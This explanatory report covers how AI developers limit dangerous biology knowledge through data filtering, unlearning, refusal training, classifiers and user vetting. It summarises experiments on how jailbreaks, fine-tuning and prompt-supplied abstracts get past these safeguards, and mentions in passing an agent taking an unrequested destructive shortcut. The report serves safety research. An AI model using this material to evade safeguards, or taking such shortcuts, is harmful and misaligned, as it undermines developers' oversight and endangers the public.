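# Filtered and unrestricted AI training: how limits on information affect an AI system's safety

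## Where can an AI system's access to information be restricted?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. What the model can say about chemistry, law, or AI itself depends on that writing, on later training, and on any documents it receives while running. Developers can restrict each of these, and many do so for safety, because a model that explains influenza to a medical student might also help someone make the virus more dangerous.

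Developers restrict information to keep a model ignorant of dangerous facts and to make it act more consistently as its developers and users intend. These two aims are easy to confuse, and researchers disagree about how well the restrictions serve either one and what drawbacks they have.

This section follows a single document, a virology paper on the mutations that let a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. Public health laboratories want that information so they can watch for the mutations in the wild, but a would-be bioterrorist might want it too. Researchers use the term "dual-use" for knowledge that is useful both for good work and for serious harm.

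### The paper in training

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make a model, starting with gathering and cleaning text to form a collection called a corpus. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* reports that the corpus for one current model contains more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

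The earliest way a developer can stop the paper is data filtering, the removal of selected text before the model learns from it. A filter may search for listed keywords or use a classifier, a small AI model that sorts documents into acceptable and unacceptable. Filtering comes closer than any other restriction to removing knowledge outright, though strictly it prevents the knowledge from forming. Catching one paper achieves little if a review article and a thesis contain the same findings, so the developer has to filter a whole subject. Even then, a model may arrive at a dangerous capability by combining pieces of material that each look harmless, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025).

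A developer that says it filters its data may not have removed the virology paper. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal information, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to the future. None of those steps would remove the paper. OpenAI came closer with a model that it released in 2025 for anyone to download. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation, which describes filtering "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Filtering is also the usual safeguard in AI models that learn from genetic sequences or proteins instead of prose. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants.

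If the paper gets through, the model learns from it during pretraining, the first and largest training stage, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which predicts text and has broad knowledge but hasn't been taught to behave in any particular way. The paper's findings are now slight changes across many weights, mixed with the effects of everything else in the corpus, so there is no single entry to find and delete. Some researchers try to solve this by confining knowledge of a dual-use subject to a small set of weights during training, so that they can remove those weights before deployment. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that the developer can then have two models, one with the capability for trusted users and one without it.

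Midtraining, the next stage, has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually shorter than pretraining and richer in specialised material such as code and mathematics. *ReMiT* (2026) describes a shift from quantity of data to quality, while the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, falls to nearly zero. Scientific papers are the kind of text developers tend to add at this stage. A developer who filtered the pretraining corpus but not the midtraining data could therefore still train the model on the virology paper.

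Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or other AI systems rate highly. This stage includes refusal training, in which some of the examples pair a request for help with a weapon with a polite refusal. The model will now usually decline to explain how to make the virus more transmissible, but the paper's findings are still in the weights. The Frontier Model Forum describes current safety training as changing a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities. Fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo the safety training. A jailbreak, a prompt that disguises a forbidden request or splits it into innocent-looking steps, can get round it without any further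 training.

A model that refuses to share information still has that information, unlike a model that never learned it. Users may therefore be able to get the information by pressuring the model.

In unlearning, a developer changes a trained model so that it no longer shows some knowledge it had acquired, either by training over the knowledge or by disrupting the internal processing that leads to it. This would count as removal if it worked completely. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) warns that modest effort may reverse unlearning, and that a model may also regenerate the missing knowledge from related subjects. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtering as a defence for downloadable models, quotes an explanation from earlier work by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over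 capabilities that remain underneath. If that is right, much of what is called unlearning only hides the knowledge.

### The paper at run time

Developers must build a service around a trained model before people can use it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. Developers can add restrictions to such a system without changing the models' weights.

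Developers also need to restrict access to information after training, because a model can still read a paper that was filtered out of its training data. A user who has a copy can paste it into the conversation and ask questions about it, and web search can give the model access when the user doesn't have a copy. Developers can reduce this access by limiting tools. They might control which sites the model may visit, keep it in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), or restrict its use of specialised biology software. These limits don't change what the model's weights already contain, and they are hard to set because legitimate research needs the same tools. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, add to the difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that such systems may help users rebuild capabilities that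 developers deliberately filtered out.

Classifiers are also used at this stage to check conversations. An input classifier examines the request and an output classifier examines the answer, and either can stop the exchange. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that passes a question meant for the company's Fable 5 model to Opus 5, which has less biological ability, when a classifier flags it. Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology queries to Fable 5, then narrowed the restriction in August 2026 so that it blocked far fewer everyday health and classroom questions. Virology questions remained blocked. The classifier blocked the use of Fable 5's biological abilities without removing them.

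Access can also depend on who the user is. Some developers check users' identity or research and lift certain blocks for those who pass. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has safeguards that limit it in risky areas, while life scientists can apply for access to Mythos. Two people can therefore ask the same underlying model the same question about the virology paper and get different answers.

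### What survives when the weights are public

Classifiers, tool limits and vetting all depend on the developer running the model. Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's service, where the developer can monitor and block use. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The term is looser than "open source" because most developers who publish weights don't release the training code and data. Some companies offer an intermediate arrangement, in which customers can fine-tune a closed model through the company's service.

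Publishing a model's weights has large benefits. Researchers can examine the model directly, small organisations can adapt it to neglected languages, and a clinic can run it without sending patient records to anyone else. But whoever downloads the weights decides which safeguards to keep.

| Restriction | Effect on the paper's findings | After release of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Keeps them out of the weights | Holds until someone trains the findings back in |
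| Unlearning | Aims to remove them, often only hides them | Modest fine-tuning may reverse it |
| Refusal training | Hides them | Fine-tuning can strip it out quickly |
| Input and output classifiers | Block their use | Gone, unless the new operator installs some |
| Limits on search and tools | Block a route to them | Gone; the new operator chooses the tools |
| Vetting of users | Blocks their use by some people | Gone |

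Filtering holds up best because the model has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover, so the attacker has to find suitable texts and train the model on them. Researchers call the amount of further training it takes to undo a safeguard its tamper resistance. Tamper resistance is a matter of degree and doesn't mean that a safeguard is permanent.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. A hosting site can take the model down, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines, so a flaw can remain in those copies that the developer of a closed service could fix for every user. Closed models carry some of the same risk, because a thief who stole the weights would get the model without the classifiers and identity checks around it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

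### Knowledge and disposition

Developers can keep virology papers out of a model's training data so that it stays ignorant of their contents, since a model cannot reveal what it does not know, however cleverly someone asks. Filtering can also target a model's disposition, because the model learns from its training data how people behave, what AI systems are like and what an assistant is expected to do. Some researchers suspect that text about AI systems turning on their makers helps to produce that behavior, a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment. A developer acting on that suspicion could leave the virology papers in and remove those texts instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the composition of the pretraining data among the places where the company improved the model's alignment, which concerns its conduct.

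Filtering can aim to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model or to improve the model's disposition, and evidence that it achieves one aim is not evidence that it achieves the other. A biology exam can show that a model lacks knowledge of virology, but not whether it deceives its users. A model that behaves well in every trial may still know the dangerous findings of a virology paper and reveal them in response to a good jailbreak. Keeping that knowledge out protects against malicious users. Disposition matters even when every user means well, for instance when an agent working unattended takes a destructive shortcut that nobody asked for.

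The two kinds of filtering may also succeed at different rates. A precise scientific fact comes from a small subset of documents, and without them a model has little to reconstruct it from. Rudeness, or a willingness to go along with a harmful request, requires no precise knowledge, and a model can learn it from almost any large body of human writing. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this explains why filtering seems to work for biology and not for toxicity. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also treats dangerous capabilities and misalignment as separate directions for filtering, but hypothesises that its results on capabilities extend to misalignment. That may be true, but it needs separate experiments, because a virology test doesn't measure misalignment.

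### The case for filtering and the case against

The argument for filtering training data starts from the poor record of safeguards applied later. EleutherAI, which co-led the *Deep Ignorance* study, reasons in a companion article that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help with a bomb if it has no idea how to make one. Refusals and input filters suppress knowledge that is still in the model, and jailbreaks keep getting past them. They are plausible defences only where the developer can monitor conversations, which rules out open-weight models. Filtering may help closed models too. If determined attempts to elicit the knowledge fail, the developer has a strong argument that the capability is absent and need not rely on every classifier working every time. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* concedes that data filters are hard to get right for dual-use material,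 but still judges them the safer option while robust post-training safeguards are lacking.

The opposing view, that developers should train on everything and then post-train well, is strongest for closed models. Its main premise is that dangerous and valuable knowledge are often the same. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and Anthropic notes that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. The Frontier Model Forum judges that removing all dual-use text would severely degrade a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. Developers must also decide what to filter before anyone has asked a question, while refusals and classifiers can respond to the actual request, and vetting can take account of the person. Mistakes in these later defences are also easier to correct. Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier within weeks,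 whereas putting lost text back into a model means more training. Some researchers also argue that a model needs to have seen harmful behaviour to recognise and resist it, in which case filtering could make its conduct worse. And since a filtered model can still read a virology paper that a user pastes in, the later defences have to be good anyway.

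## How is dangerous knowledge filtered out of training data, and does it work?

The most detailed public experiment on filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained a set of language models that differed only in what the researchers removed from the training text. One model was trained on the unfiltered text, so comparing the others with it shows what the filtering did. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for commercial models. By 2025 several developers had mentioned filtering their data for safety, but none had published exactly what they removed, how much, or what difference it made.

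O'Brien and colleagues needed to measure dangerous knowledge without handling any. They used WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy test, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. Its 1,273 multiple-choice questions cover facts closely related to bioweapons work but fairly harmless in themselves. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. One sample question is about which mutations kept appearing when H5N1 bird flu spread through the air in a mammal experiment. The virology paper in the previous section contains the answer. Li and colleagues also released 24,453 scientific papers on the test's subjects, including the ones behind the questions, and 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used the first collection as examples of what to remove and the second as examples of what to keep.

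### A list of words, then a classifier

The pretraining corpus held about 410 million web documents. Running a large language model on every one takes a lot of compute, so O'Brien and colleagues began with a blocklist of terms, which takes much less. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to search 15,231 of the bioweapons-related papers for scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, and then to judge whether each term, taken alone, had to do with biological risk. They then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A random sample of the blocklist includes "filoviruses", the family that Ebola belongs to, but also "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly".

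A computer can search for these terms without an AI model. Documents that contain fewer than two of them stay in the corpus without further checks. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this way.

Documents with two or more terms from the word list can go on to a classifier. The word "pathogen" appears both in advice about covering your cough and in papers on growing viruses, so a word list alone cannot separate the two. The team fine-tuned a small text-sorting model, ModernBERT-Large, on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate how likely a passage is to contain the unwanted knowledge. Nearly all the expert labels were for scientific papers, but the same facts might appear on the web in a lecture or an exam, so the team used a language model to rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams. They added these to the classifier's training set, along with a sample of ordinary web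 pages.

The classifier reads a long document in chunks, and one suspicious chunk is enough to reject the whole document. The team also set the threshold for suspicion low, at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. They preferred losing harmless text to letting unwanted text through.

They tested several combinations of the blocklist and the classifier, and most of their results concern two. The strong filter uses only the blocklist and removes every document with two or more blocked terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter handles pretraining data the same way but adds the classifier at midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of documents. They replaced those documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the model still trained on a normal amount of science. In pretraining, they made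 up for the removed text by training the filtered models twice on a small part of the remaining corpus.

Running both stages on all the data added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training, and about half of that came from having Llama write examples for the classifier.

### Counting the mistakes

In a test on labelled documents, the blocklist flagged 98% of those related to bioweapons. But only 44% of the documents it flagged were related to bioweapons, even though more than a third of all the documents in the test were. Such documents are much rarer on the open web, so a larger share of what the blocklist flags there would probably be unrelated to bioweapons.

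As an invented example, suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 100,000 harmful ones, or one in a thousand. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would remove 95,000 harmful documents and miss 5,000. It would also remove 4,995,000 of the 99.9 million harmless documents, or about 53 for each harmful document removed.

Now add a classifier that rereads only the flagged documents. It upholds 95% of the correct flags and releases 90% of the wrong ones.

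| Invented example | First filter only | With the classifier added |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 95,000 | 90,250 |
| Harmful documents missed | 5,000 | 9,750 |
| Harmless documents removed | 4,995,000 | 499,500 |
| Harmful share of everything removed | 1.9% | 15.3% |

The classifier restores about 4.5 million harmless documents to the training data, but it also restores 4,750 harmful ones, nearly doubling the number of harmful documents that reach the model, to 9,750. Even after this second check, more than four in five of the removed documents are harmless. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much a model can learn from 9,750 scattered documents, which can't be determined from the error rates alone.

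The real filters seem to have made similar mistakes. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of documents. When the team raised the classifier's threshold from 0.01 to 0.5 and used it on the pretraining data, the share removed fell to 0.94%. By the classifier's estimate, only about one in nine of the documents the blocklist removed contained a passage that was more likely than not to be a problem.

O'Brien and colleagues also published random samples of the midtraining documents that the weak filter removed after the classifier had checked them. They include a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Documents about the pandemic's social and economic effects were a common error, since the pandemic had spread disease vocabulary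 across the web. The samples also include research on hepatitis B patients and on rejected lung transplants, which a developer would presumably rather keep.

Better classifiers would keep the basketball tournament in the training data, but they may not help as much with the medical research because, according to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), hazardous and benign knowledge in dual-use fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal explanations. The paper proposes leaving the hazardous sentences in the training text and putting a special marker in front of each one. This preserves useful science, but it also exposes the model to the hazardous knowledge, and filtering is attractive for open-weight models because it prevents that.

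### What the filtered models knew

Each model in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. That is small by current standards; the corpus for GPT-6 Astra is at least 18 times as large.

Always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, with no knowledge of biology. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw the options without the questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions of the test before comparing scores. The first drops the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly, leaving 868. In the second, known as a cloze test, the model sees only the question, and the researchers measure the probability it assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation. This stops the model from comparing the answers with one another.

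| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, guessable questions removed | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the cloze test, which hides the answer options, the filtered models do about as well as random guessing. When they can see the options, they score 9 or 10 points above chance, even after the guessable questions are removed. Some knowledge may have got through the filter, or the models may be good at eliminating unlikely answers. The claim that filtering brought the models down to chance is therefore true only of the cloze test.

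Another possible explanation for the low scores is that the filters removed so many biology quizzes that the models had trouble with the format. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 extra multiple-choice items. Both gained about two points on WMDP-Bio and the gap between them stayed the same, so unfamiliarity with quizzes doesn't explain the low scores.

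Filtering barely reduced general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by less than two points, and the weak filter had almost no effect on it. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and may only reflect variation between training runs. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing nearly a tenth of the data did so little damage, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than about filtering too much.

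That conclusion may depend on having spare text. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one because enough text remained to replace what the filters removed. A developer that already uses all the good text it can find has no spare text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove low-quality text rather than dangerous text, and finds that with enough computing power for a given pool of data, models do best with no filtering. If the same is true of safety filters, losing harmless documents would hurt a large developer's models more than it hurt those of O'Brien and colleagues.

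### Attacks on the filtered models

A low score before any retraining isn't enough for open-weight release, since anyone can retrain the model afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that had done well in earlier comparisons. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing when the forbidden subject comes up. In some versions, the team added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal states during training to make the safeguard harder to defeat.

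Filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well as long as nobody changed the model's weights. Circuit breaking gave lower scores when the answer options were visible, and filtering did when they were hidden. Filtering also held up better on average against an automated search for strings of characters that draw out correct answers, while circuit breaking did better when the attacker put 16 solved questions into the prompt.

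The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than the circuit-broken model. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on the papers from which Li and colleagues drew the WMDP exam questions, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. All the scores rose, but the circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of this training, while the filtered models were still noticeably below it at the end. The team reports that filtering improved on existing post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten.

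Fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles had no effect on the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores, but it quickly broke the circuit breakers. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents could accidentally remove that kind of safeguard.

O'Brien and colleagues call their result tamper resistance rather than robustness, because they expect enough good training data to defeat any filter. By their definition, a model resists tampering if it stays below the unfiltered model's score, so a resistant model can still learn a good deal. They also concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. Expert-chosen training text is likely to be harder to get than computing time. When the team attacked with 80,000 of the most suspicious documents their filter had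 removed, scores rose less than with the WMDP papers.

Filtering offered almost no protection when the attacker supplied the facts. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers, and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract but nearly matched the unfiltered model when they had it. Filtering had removed particular facts but not the ability to read a scientific abstract and use the information in it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model did protect against a supplied abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that also used fine-tuning.

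O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could find the paper without the model's help, so the model may add little. This is reasonable if finding the paper is the hard part, but language models are good at explaining difficult papers to beginners, so it is less reassuring if the hard part is understanding it.

### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) published a similar experiment from Anthropic, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in the same month. Their filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reported that it reduced the model's accuracy on harmful questions by "33% relative", with no significant loss on any of their tests of useful ability. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% on WMDP questions and the filtered one 30.8%.

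The two figures are only 2.9 percentage points apart. The 33% comes from subtracting the score that a model would get by guessing:

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's lead over chance was about 33% smaller than the unfiltered model's. Subtracting the chance score is fair, because random guessing gets a quarter of the answers right, but it makes a small change sound large. The filtered model got about three more questions wrong per hundred than the unfiltered model. If each correct answer came from either knowledge or a blind guess, knowledge accounted for about 12 correct answers per hundred questions in the unfiltered model and about 8 in the filtered model.

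The drop is several times larger than the 0.4-point margin of error on each score, so it is probably real. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so even perfect filtering could have lowered its score by at most 8.7 points. The result is decent evidence that filtering has an effect, but it only weakly indicates how large the effect would be in a model with extensive knowledge.

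On the same scale, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed half of the lead over chance when the answer options were visible and guessable questions were excluded, and 84% when the options were hidden. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ. One likely reason for the gap is that O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much, while Chen and colleagues chose a setting at which useful abilities held steady. When Chen and colleagues filtered more aggressively, the main loss was in harmless chemistry and biology.

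The team's most instructive result may be a failure. They built six kinds of classifier, ranging from a simple search for dangerous names to a version in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each document against a written description of harmful content. They graded most of these by F1, which combines how many harmful documents a classifier catches with how many of its flags are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1. Sonnet scored highest at 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the entire corpus, so the team scanned it with the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second step.

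This resembles the two-stage filter in the invented example. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, although the filtering should have made them do worse. Using the small classifier alone worked best. Chen and colleagues suspect that their grades for the classifiers were unreliable. They had no labelled web pages, so they tested the classifiers on documents that Claude wrote, which look different from real pretraining text. A catch rate like the 95% in the invented example is reliable only if the documents used to measure it resemble the real training data.

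### Filtering words instead of documents

O'Brien's and Chen's filters both keep or discard whole documents. If a news report on a war contains two paragraphs about an outbreak of disease, a document filter must either discard the whole report or keep those paragraphs. Even short passages can affect what a model learns. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents that contained occasional scraps of French, and researchers later found that the model could manage some basic French.

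In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford test two ways to filter out only the unwanted tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads these tokens but isn't trained to predict them. This keeps the surrounding sentence readable, but the model may still learn something from context. Removal also replaces each unwanted token with a blank placeholder, which prevents that learning but leaves gaps in the text.

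The models were too small to show any dangerous capability, so the researchers used medicine as the forget domain, the subject the model is meant not to know, and everything else as the retain domain. They paid particular attention to biology because it is close enough to medicine that an imprecise filter could also reduce what the model knows about it.

Labelling billions of separate tokens is harder than labelling whole documents. Rathi and Radford began with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable subject. They took one that other researchers had built for Google's Gemma 2 model and found about 600 medical features. If a token strongly activated at least two of these, they labelled it medical, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that showed some medical activity, so the whole phrase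 "insert the catheter" gets the label and not just the last word. Running this tool on an entire corpus would take far too much computation, so they used its labels to train a small classifier that needs much less. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" may refer to influenza or to malware.

Filtering individual tokens was more precise than filtering whole documents. When both methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, the models trained on token-filtered data were better at biology.

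Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They measured how well each model predicted the text of medical papers, then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. Matching their largest model with token removal would take about one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train it, and matching their largest model with document filtering would take about one thirtieth. Both gaps were smaller for smaller models.

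The figure of 7,000 describes wasted training effort, not how much less the model knew. The researchers acknowledge that token filtering directly interferes with predicting medical text, so they also gave their largest models ordinary questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. An AI judge rated the token-filtered models' free-text answers to common health questions roughly ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Biology scores dipped slightly, and scores in other subjects didn't change.

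A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even when that subject was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing more of the ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model did well because it only has to detect unfamiliar words. Consistent with this, it had more trouble telling one medical specialty from another.

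When the researchers randomly flipped some labels, filtering became much less effective, and the first few errors did the most damage. A poor classifier could still work if they set it to remove far more text than necessary and then trained a larger model, which could learn the retain domain from the remaining text. However, this sacrificed some general ability. O'Brien and colleagues made a similar choice when they set a low threshold for removing text.

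Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that the trend reverses in models hundreds of times larger. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or work it out from a handful of documents that it finds while running. In the invented corpus, a very large model might learn a great deal from the 9,750 missed documents, even if a small model learned nothing from them. Testing on medicine may also make filtering look more effective than it would be elsewhere, because medicine is a very broad domain, and Bengio and colleagues judge that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

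More recent work combines filtering with active suppression. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models on filtered text and periodically adjusted their weights to make them worse at predicting medical text. At one billion weights, a model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of fine-tuning on medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. The trade-off between this protection and damage to other knowledge improved as the models got larger. These results are encouraging, but one billion weights is still small, and the study again used medicine as a stand-in for weapons.

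### What a multiple-choice test misses

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether teaching a filtered model false information would protect it further. They had Claude rewrite the WMDP papers with the facts changed and added the results to the midtraining data. This didn't help much, and in several tests it raised the WMDP-Bio scores, even though false facts can't teach a model true ones. The researchers suspect that the documents made the model familiar enough with the language of biology to spot plausible answers, which suggests that a model can easily score higher on WMDP-Bio without learning more of the biology it tests.

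The experiment also has a circularity, because the blocklist terms and the exam questions both came from the WMDP papers. This made the filter very well suited to removing the knowledge the exam tests. A developer worried about real weapons has to decide which knowledge is dangerous without a ready-made set of exam questions, and *Deep Ignorance* does not address that problem. Its results show that a filter can remove a subject once somebody has defined it with thousands of examples.

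The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, gives WMDP-Bio scores of 78% to 86% for four current open-weight models, compared with 53% for the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*. One of the four, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 86.3%, almost the same as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, although OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data.

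OpenAI's filter may still have worked. It may have targeted material much more dangerous than anything in WMDP-Bio, and the model might have scored even higher without it. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell, because there is no public version of the model trained without the filter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* raises the same problem with the genetic model Evo 2. The OpenAI model's score does show that a developer can truthfully report filtering for biosecurity and still release a model that does very well on the standard test of biosecurity knowledge.

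A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without being able to help make a weapon, because the test covers facts, while laboratory work depends heavily on noticing why an experiment went wrong. OpenAI used a wider set of tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). In one, the model has to find errors in real laboratory procedures that aren't available online, including errors in hands-on steps such as how to break up a tissue sample. Another has 70 open questions that only a small number of experts could answer. A low score on WMDP-Bio is still much more informative than a high one, since a model that lacks the basic facts is unlikely to be much use as a laboratory adviser.

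Tests of forbidden knowledge also don't measure damage to neighbouring subjects, and a general exam like MMLU may be too broad to detect it. *RippleBench* (2025) provides a finer measure, with about 353,000 questions that start from the topics in WMDP-Bio, extend through related Wikipedia articles, and are sorted by distance from the starting topics. It was designed to track the side effects of unlearning, but the same questions could be used to check whether filtering out material on anthrax also removed knowledge of how to treat ordinary skin infections.

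Harder tests would not help much with the models in these experiments, because a model with a few billion weights would probably fail at laboratory troubleshooting even with unfiltered data. To find out whether filtering removes that ability, researchers would have to train a very large model twice, once with the dangerous material and once without. Only a few companies can afford to do this, and O'Brien and colleagues note that those companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep details of their training data private.

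## Can a filtered model regain what was left out?

A filtered model can regain missing knowledge through further training, by working it out from the text the filter let through, or by looking it up while running. Researchers have studied further training most closely. Much of their evidence comes from models trained on protein or DNA sequences instead of prose, because these models are small enough to train many times with different material left out.

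### Protein models that never saw a virus

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict letters that its developers have hidden, and in doing so learns a good deal about how proteins work. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Aaron Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained such models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They used an established design, ESM-2, and left viral proteins out of the training data for some of the models.

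They compared four filters. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it.

| Proteins removed | Number | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| From viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| From viruses that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| From all viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| From all viruses, plus close relatives of viral proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

In one test, a model ranks mutations by how well the altered protein should still work, and the researchers compare its ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For the model with 3 billion weights, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124. The average on non-viral proteins changed by less than 0.009 at every model size. The filtered model also got worse at predicting hidden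 letters in viral proteins and which distant parts of a viral protein touch when it folds.

Filtering weakened larger models more, because the unfiltered models became much better at ranking viral mutations as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The filtered models made only about 36% of that improvement, though they made 99% of the improvement on other proteins. The 36% estimate is imprecise, with a margin of 13% to 60%.

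Most of the filtered model's loss in performance came from one family of viruses, the retroviruses, which include HIV. Six of the 31 sets of viral measurements came from this family. The correlation on those six fell by 0.342, which accounts for more than half of the overall drop. Retroviruses also accounted for about 78% of the filtered model's extra errors in predicting hidden letters. On nine sets of measurements from the influenza family, the correlation fell by only 0.018, so the filtered model ranked flu mutations about as well as the unfiltered model despite being trained without flu proteins.

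Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering tended to reduce performance most where the unfiltered model was strongest. ESM-2 models are fairly weak on viral proteins in general, so for many families there was little performance to lose. The average of 0.124 is therefore a poor guide to any particular virus. For bird flu, the influenza figure is more informative, and it suggests that the filter made almost no difference.

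### The price of putting it back

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the withheld viral proteins for up to 1.3 billion tokens, compared with about 315 billion in pretraining. They counted an ability as recovered once the filtered model matched the unfiltered model of the same size.

Of the abilities the largest model regained, predicting hidden letters took the longest. It required between 12 and 20 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, which would cost $47 to $79 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assumed. Regaining the ability to rank mutations would cost roughly $16 to $23. The table applies the same rate to the computation the researchers reported for smaller models.

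| Weights | Change in viral mutation correlation after filtering | Cost of restoring hidden-letter prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.001 | Under $0.15 |
| 35 million | −0.002 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | −0.019 | $1 to $1.50 |
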